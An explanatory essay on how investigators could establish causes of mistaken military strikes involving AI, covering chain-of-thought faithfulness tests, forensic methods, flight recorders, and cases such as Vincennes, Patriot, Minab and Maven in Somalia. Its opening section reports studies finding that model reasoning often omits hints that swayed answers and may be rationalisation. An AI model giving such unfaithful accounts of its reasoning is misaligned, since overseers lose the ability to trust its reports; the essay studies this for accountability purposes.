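Some decision-support systems use a language model, which may read intelligence reports and write a recommendation with reasons. Many such models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Researchers have repeatedly found that a chain of thought can leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like a log of how the model reached its conclusion.

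To test whether a chain of thought reveals what influenced a model's answer, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time. The hint points to a particular option, for example by saying that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

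In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. For hints that worked by flattering the user's opinion, the rate was only 53.9%.

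Some of these figures depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Exam questions with planted hints also differ from intelligence reports. Still, even the best model left out the hint in about one case in ten, and an investigator looking at a single attack could not tell from the text whether the model had made a similar omission.

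Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer may just leave out most of what came before it. Either way, a system that stores only the paragraph shown to the operator would lose much of the evidence.

Investigators can run a version of the hint test. Suppose a language model recommended the drilling truck as a target, citing its mast and warm engine. One of the reports the model read contained an analyst's remark, "probably a launcher". Because many language models choose their words partly at random, the investigators run the saved input 50 times with the remark and 50 times without it. If the model recommends the truck 46 times with the remark and 9 times without, the remark had a large effect that does not appear in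 the written reasons.

Investigators can also test the reasons in the model's chain of thought. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors presented as decisive, then checking whether the model behaves as the text implied. If the engine's heat was presented as decisive, deleting the heat reading should change the recommendation.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties that such tests can measure. A chain of thought is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the original input adds little further information about the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The text about the truck is incomplete, because the analyst's remark affected the recommendation other than through the text. If investigators rewrote the text to argue that the vehicle was a drilling rig and the model still recommended an attack, the text would also be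 unnecessary, and probably a rationalisation.

Written reasoning sometimes reflects how a model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which it tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A model may depend on its written steps when it has to combine times and distances from six reports, but it doesn't need any to repeat an analyst's guess.

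### Root cause analysis joined to digital forensics

Unlike replay, which starts with the model and works outward, root cause analysis starts with the accident. Investigators in fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power use it to trace the events and conditions that allowed the accident, including the lack of safeguards that should have been there. Some lawyers and engineers want to combine this with digital forensics, the practice of preserving, examining and presenting digital evidence so that a court can rely on it.

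In the combined procedure, investigators secure the logs first and then write a list of questions, each with a test that could answer it. They can check the logs to see whether the model received a clear picture of the truck, but they need experiments on the model to find out why it labeled the truck a "launcher" rather than a "crane". Answers raise new questions, so investigators revise the list over several rounds. The forensic report is then one part of a wider account that also covers training, maintenance, staffing and supervision.

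Investigators can learn a lot from good logs before anyone tries to explain the network's behavior. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its data showed that the system had detected her and tracked her until the crash, but had never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Investigators could therefore rule out a failure to detect her and concentrate on why the classification and prediction had failed.

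The combined procedure is stronger than LIME or Shapley values alone because it includes checking the explanation against physical evidence, witnesses and logs. But its supporters recommend both as forensic tools, and an interested party can adjust their results. Where the answer rests on these tools, supporters are too optimistic in arguing that the procedure can already give courts the information they need to decide who is liable for an AI accident.

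### Checks before and after a flight

*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen's 2024 doctoral thesis at Delft, treats the drone as a closed box, which avoids the need to explain its model. It adapts an existing method called the Glass Box. Before a flight, people turn broad values and rules into observable requirements. After the flight, they check whether the drone met those requirements, then hold a review and apply the lessons to the next mission.

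Verdiesen's example is a military surveillance drone that has no contact with its operator in flight. It must stay within its area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid electronic warfare threats. She models the checks before and after the flight as coloured Petri nets, diagrams in which markers carrying data move from one stage to the next when certain conditions hold. A planned route that crosses the restricted zone would fail the check before take-off. If the route passed but the recorded flight crossed the zone, the check after the flight would reveal it.

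People can do these checks without understanding neural networks, and the answer doesn't depend on which explanation method is used. This approach also produces evidence of what the planners required before anyone knew how the mission would end, which makes it harder to invent a convenient rule afterward.

But the attack on the drilling truck could pass all three checks. The drone might have stayed in its area, avoided the restricted zone and met no jamming, and still have sent back a picture that the model mislabelled. A unit could add requirements closer to the error, such as a second source for every attack or use of the model only on terrain where it has been tested. These would show whether people and machines kept to the plan, but would not explain the 0.91. The method also finds only breaches of rules that somebody thought to write, and Verdiesen's implementation is a worked concept,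 not an operational trial.

### The ethical black box

Every approach so far depends on records that survive. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal state data so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident.

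The box would supply evidence, but people would still have to work out the explanation. For the drilling truck, a recorder on the drone could save the raw images and, if the model ran on board, its inputs and scores. The ground station would need a separate recorder, with a matching clock, to capture what the screen showed and what the operator did in those 20 seconds. An aircraft's recorder can survive a crash, but one inside an exploding weapon probably would not, so the weapon would have to transmit its most important records before impact. If a drone came down in enemy territory, its recorder could also reveal how the system recognises targets, which is a reason to encrypt the data.

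Someone also has to protect the recording from the people it might embarrass. If the system sent a hash of each recording to an outside body at the time of the attack, investigators could later detect any change to the file. The hash would not restore a recording that the armed force had deleted, or oblige the force to hand one over.

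## What investigators of mistaken strikes have been able to find out

Some air-defence systems recorded their own data long before anyone proposed an ethical black box. Crews using such systems shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly jets in 2003. The systems followed rules that people had written, so investigators did not have to interpret a neural network.

### The tapes from the USS Vincennes

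On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack. They had very little time, because the airliner had taken off only about seven minutes earlier.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, stored radar tracks and other data on tape. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's inquiry, compared the tapes with the crew's statements.

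| | What some crew members reported | What the tapes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet when the ship fired |
| Speed | Accelerating | About 380 knots, normal for a climbing airliner |
| Identification signal | A code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s | A civilian code |

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to misread correct data. The F-14 code probably resulted from how the equipment was set. The operator had set it to listen at the distance of Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used, and did not move the setting as the airliner flew on. The signal may have come from a military plane on the ground.

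Without the tapes, Fogarty would have had to weigh several sailors' sincere reports that the airliner was descending against what a nearby frigate had seen. But the tapes could not show what people in the command centre had said or heard, and analysts later proposed an explanation that depends on this. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the frigate's number. It later gave 4474 to a distant American aircraft that was descending. If the captain asked about 4474, someone could have truthfully answered that it was going down.

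The US military punished nobody. Fogarty's inquiry judged the captain by the information he had been given, much of which was wrong. The captain later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

The tapes proved that Aegis had measured the aircraft correctly, so a better explanation of the system's reasoning would not have changed the finding. However, the crew might not have attacked if the display had been better. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. With an upward arrow, they could have seen this at a glance.

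### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British board of inquiry published its findings on the Tornado in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile because its flight path met the criteria for one. The board found those criteria much too broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, rather than only those that Iraq might fire.

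Several safeguards then failed together. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery was operating alone, without the communications link that would have given its crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

The board could establish why the computer assigned the label because the criteria were written down. It was less certain why the aircraft's reply was missing, and could conclude only that a power failure was the most likely reason.

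The crew in this case needed a working link to someone who knew that a Tornado was returning to base. If the battery had displayed a complete and faithful explanation, "flight path matches an anti-radiation missile", the wrong label would have been more convincing. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that an operator mainly needs the system's reasons.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the Patriot system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the war that took place, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. An error rate that looks excellent in testing can still be dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly. If every sortie had passed one battery, and the system had misclassified only one friendly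 aircraft in 10,000, it would have made about four such errors.

The F/A-18 case shows that a system's mode can matter more than how it classifies a target. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons, the operators saw a false ballistic missile track and ordered the launchers made ready, but did not intend to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A log of the mode and the order would explain the launch better than an account of the false track, which would explain only why there seemed to be a target.

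Neither published report blamed an individual. The British board listed failures in design, training, equipment and airspace control, and the Defense Science Board's job was to recommend improvements.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. The fullest public account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials, including some who worked on the Pentagon's inquiry. Many outlets repeated its findings without independently confirming them.

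Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the final toll announced by Minab's prosecutor in April as 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Military Times reports at least 168 people killed, citing UN and Iranian officials. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN) cites Iranian state media for at least 168 children, which may be the same total with the adults counted as children. RUSI's earlier figure was nearly 200.

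#### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

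NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because seven-year-old imagery would date from 2019, two years after the walls went up. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it showed the building without making clear what it was. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing the imagery and its date.

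Officials told Bloomberg that other safeguards had weakened too. The order to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours left less time to check each one, and the civilian-protection staff never reviewed the site. Central Command, which ran the operation, had cut its own civilian-protection team from ten people to one, according to i24NEWS's *كيف قُصفت مدرسة في إيران؟*, an Arabic summary of Bloomberg's report.

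#### What people allege about AI

Officials' accounts of AI's role have changed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes officials who told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". The same article says the school was on an AI-generated target list. In May, Lyngaas reported that it was still unclear whether AI had played any role.

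In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that overreliance on AI contributed to the attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials, some Central Command personnel had depended too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

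The Pentagon has not published this finding or the evidence for it. As reported, the finding concerns how people used the software, and no public evidence shows that an AI system mistook the school for a military building. The officials and Palantir could both be right if staff relied on a check that the software did not perform. A source told Bloomberg that after the attack Palantir built tools to review intelligence again and flag inaccuracies that people might have missed, which suggests that the earlier version did this poorly or not at all.

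An investigator would then want to know why staff expected the check. They might have been told about it in training, or misunderstood what was on the screen. Or they might have assumed, without being told anything, that advanced software would detect an old record. The investigator would learn more about this from the user manual, the training slides and a recording of the screen than from an explanation of any model's output.

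Even a faithful explanation of the recommendation could not have included the 2019 remarks unless someone had linked the two systems. On the legal question, Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. The answer depends mainly on how old the record was, how much time was available and how easily someone could have checked.

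#### What the inquiries have published

By early March, a preliminary internal review had found that the United States was probably responsible for the strike on a school in Iran. A full investigation followed, and investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review.

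The full investigation had been nearly complete for several months when Bloomberg described it in September. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. No release had been reported by late November. President Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened, although some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the strike was American.

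A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion. In October, the Pentagon's position was that the investigation was still going on, and the 30 days cannot begin while it maintains that position. The provision would not itself make the report public.

The only detailed official finding made public comes from a UN fact-finding mission. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people. Its 18-page report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission reached its finding while the Pentagon's evidence remained secret. That secrecy and the stale data used before the strike have been the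 obstacles to accountability at Minab.

### The Somalia study

On 18 November 2026, Airwars and the American news site The Intercept published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The study examined what happened after Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, brought its recognition models to Somalia in December 2017. The journalist Katrina Manson gives that date in her book *Project Maven*.

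Airwars' database of alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007 draws on statements by the US military's Africa Command, news reports, social media, photographs and internal documents (The Intercept, 2020). The study compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the published article, gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from them.

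| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike.

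The change in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful in one group, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the other. By a standard statistical test, a difference this large would appear about one time in four if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

In 2017 the Trump administration also declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The Intercept (2025) had already attributed a tripling of attacks in Somalia to relaxed targeting principles and did not mention AI.

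The looser rules came in March 2017, so about nine months of the "before" period already had them. Comparing those nine months with the period after Maven's arrival would be a sharper test, because the rules would be similar in both periods and only the later one would have Maven. There might be too few strikes for a clear answer, though.

The counts also depend on which reports Airwars includes. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, yet *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived Airwars page, gives a lower estimate of 91 for the whole campaign from 2007 to 2025. That estimate includes only deaths that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting to be fair, so the study seems to count weaker reports too. This would matter less if the weaker reports were equally common in both periods. US forces had confirmed five deaths.

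The greatest limitation is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Suppose Maven contributed to 100 of the 153 strikes and 12 of those harmed civilians, while 19 of the other 53 did. Maven's strikes would have been much safer than the rest, even though the total got worse. The reverse is equally possible. According to The Intercept, it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The study's more cautious claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is fair.

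Manson's book also reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Explanations could help engineers learn why accuracy fell elsewhere. But nobody can use explanations to assess Maven's effect on civilians until someone identifies the strikes in which it was used.

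### When nobody knows whether AI took part

Shabibi opens with one attack in which AI's role is known, though it became public only seven years later. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, the survivor, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends, and he lost his right arm.

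The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. On this account, the model was right that there was a vehicle near the raid. A saliency map of the detection could not have shown whether the men inside were a threat. The useful evidence would be what the commander knew about the vehicle, how long he had to decide, and whether anyone looked for signs that its passengers were civilians.

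In another case, an American strike in Iraq on 2 February 2024 killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Central Command told Airwars that after a comprehensive investigation there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". That settles the question if the investigators checked logs that record every use of AI, but it proves little if the military kept no such logs.

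The military was also slow to admit harm. It acknowledged only in late 2024 that the strike had probably killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. A condolence letter naming al-Rawi followed a further Pentagon report in July 2025. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. A system could record this by adding one line to each strike's record, even if no one can yet explain how its network reaches a decision.

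Investigators sometimes do not reach the question of AI. Africa Command reviewed reports that strikes near Jamaame in Somalia had killed 10 to 12 civilians in November 2025. It confirmed carrying out strikes in the area but found too little evidence to link them to the deaths. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that the command did not say whether it had interviewed survivors, relatives or hospital staff. There had also been ground fighting, so the doubt may be genuine, but witnesses could help resolve it in a way that a model's explanation could not.

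### The offices that would investigate

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and investigate it better. The plan included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the Pentagon to operate. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a review of how the department was carrying out this work. According to Military Times, the review found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

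The loss of the data platform could be especially damaging to investigations of AI. A fault in a model may look like a few unrelated accidents involving different units. If four units in four countries each attacked one drilling rig, only someone who could search all the reports together would see a pattern. An explanation of a single output would help that person decide what to search for but would not replace the search.

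The inspector general's findings came up again in September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing on military AI. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA testified that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians. She proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties, which Congress requires under a provision called Section 1057, include information about AI's involvement. Current law does not specifically require that information.

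The annual report can reveal facts that the military would otherwise barely publicise. In the 2026 edition, the United States accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If past editions had marked which strikes used AI, Shabibi could have separated them from the others, at least where the military admitted harm. Comparing error rates would also require data on the strikes that harmed nobody, which a casualty report leaves out.

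Klasing's proposal would need to define AI involvement. A model found the vehicle at Barisha, while at Minab, according to officials, people trusted software to catch an old record. If a form's only question were whether AI had selected the target, the answer could be "no" for both strikes.

At the same hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, addressed the problem of explanation more directly. He urged policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. He said that small changes in input can greatly change a statistical system's output, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a more complex system reached a recommendation. Methods for replaying a model address part of this concern if the records survive. No public account of Minab, Barisha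 or the strikes in Somalia shows that investigators got far enough to be stopped by the difficulty Chapa describes.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, asked how far the Pentagon checks whether its thousands of strikes hit their intended targets, and recommended after-action reviews to find out. Unlike investigations of disasters, these reviews would produce an error rate that includes mistakes nobody complained about. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI-supported systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed. That may be true, but Aegis also worked as designed in the 1988 shootdown that killed 290 people.

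Earlier investigators had found another gap in the records. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (2022) describes the formal US process for choosing targets, in which staff assess expected civilian harm and lawyers normally give advice. Strikes in self-defence fall outside this process, and American forces fighting the Islamic State avoided it by invoking self-defence when the threat was not so clear. The article proposes audits after strikes to deter this. An auditor could also check whether the unit had relied on a model's label as its evidence of a threat, but would first have to establish which procedure the unit had followed.

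In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what members should ask defence officials about the use of AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Congress can demand classified records and question officials under oath, which journalists and Airwars cannot do. In their March letter, more than 120 House Democrats had already asked whether the military used Maven to identify the school in Minab. Eight months later the public still had no official answer, so getting the Pentagon to reply seems harder than finding the right question.

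### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, describes this problem in general terms in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The inner box is the AI system, whose workings even its users may not understand. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, which prevents Congress, courts and the public from seeing what those users do. Each makes the other worse. Officials cannot fully explain a system's output to their overseers, who often do not know the output exists.

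Deeks wants several groups to provide checks, including Congress, government lawyers and inspectors general, technology companies and allied states. Some of these groups have limited power or conflicting interests. The inspector general could describe how the Pentagon's civilian-harm work had declined, but could not restore the staff. Palantir has an interest in showing that its software was not at fault. An ally may depend on the same software and may not want to embarrass the country that supplies it.

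Secrecy also has legitimate uses, such as keeping an enemy from learning how to avoid recognition, but this does not justify everything the Pentagon withholds. Disclosing the date of the satellite image used for Minab, or whether the strike involved AI, would reveal little about how to deceive a model. For more sensitive material, the Pentagon could let a few members of Congress and their technical staff examine the model and its logs in private.

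In the recent cases, the main obstacle has been investigators' lack of access to records. An investigator with access could read the Minab database entry, compare it with the 2019 remarks and see whether Maven displayed a warning, without understanding a neural network. The difficulty of explaining a model's output would become the main obstacle in a case like the drilling truck if investigators had every log and knew that a model had supplied the wrong label, but could not work out why.
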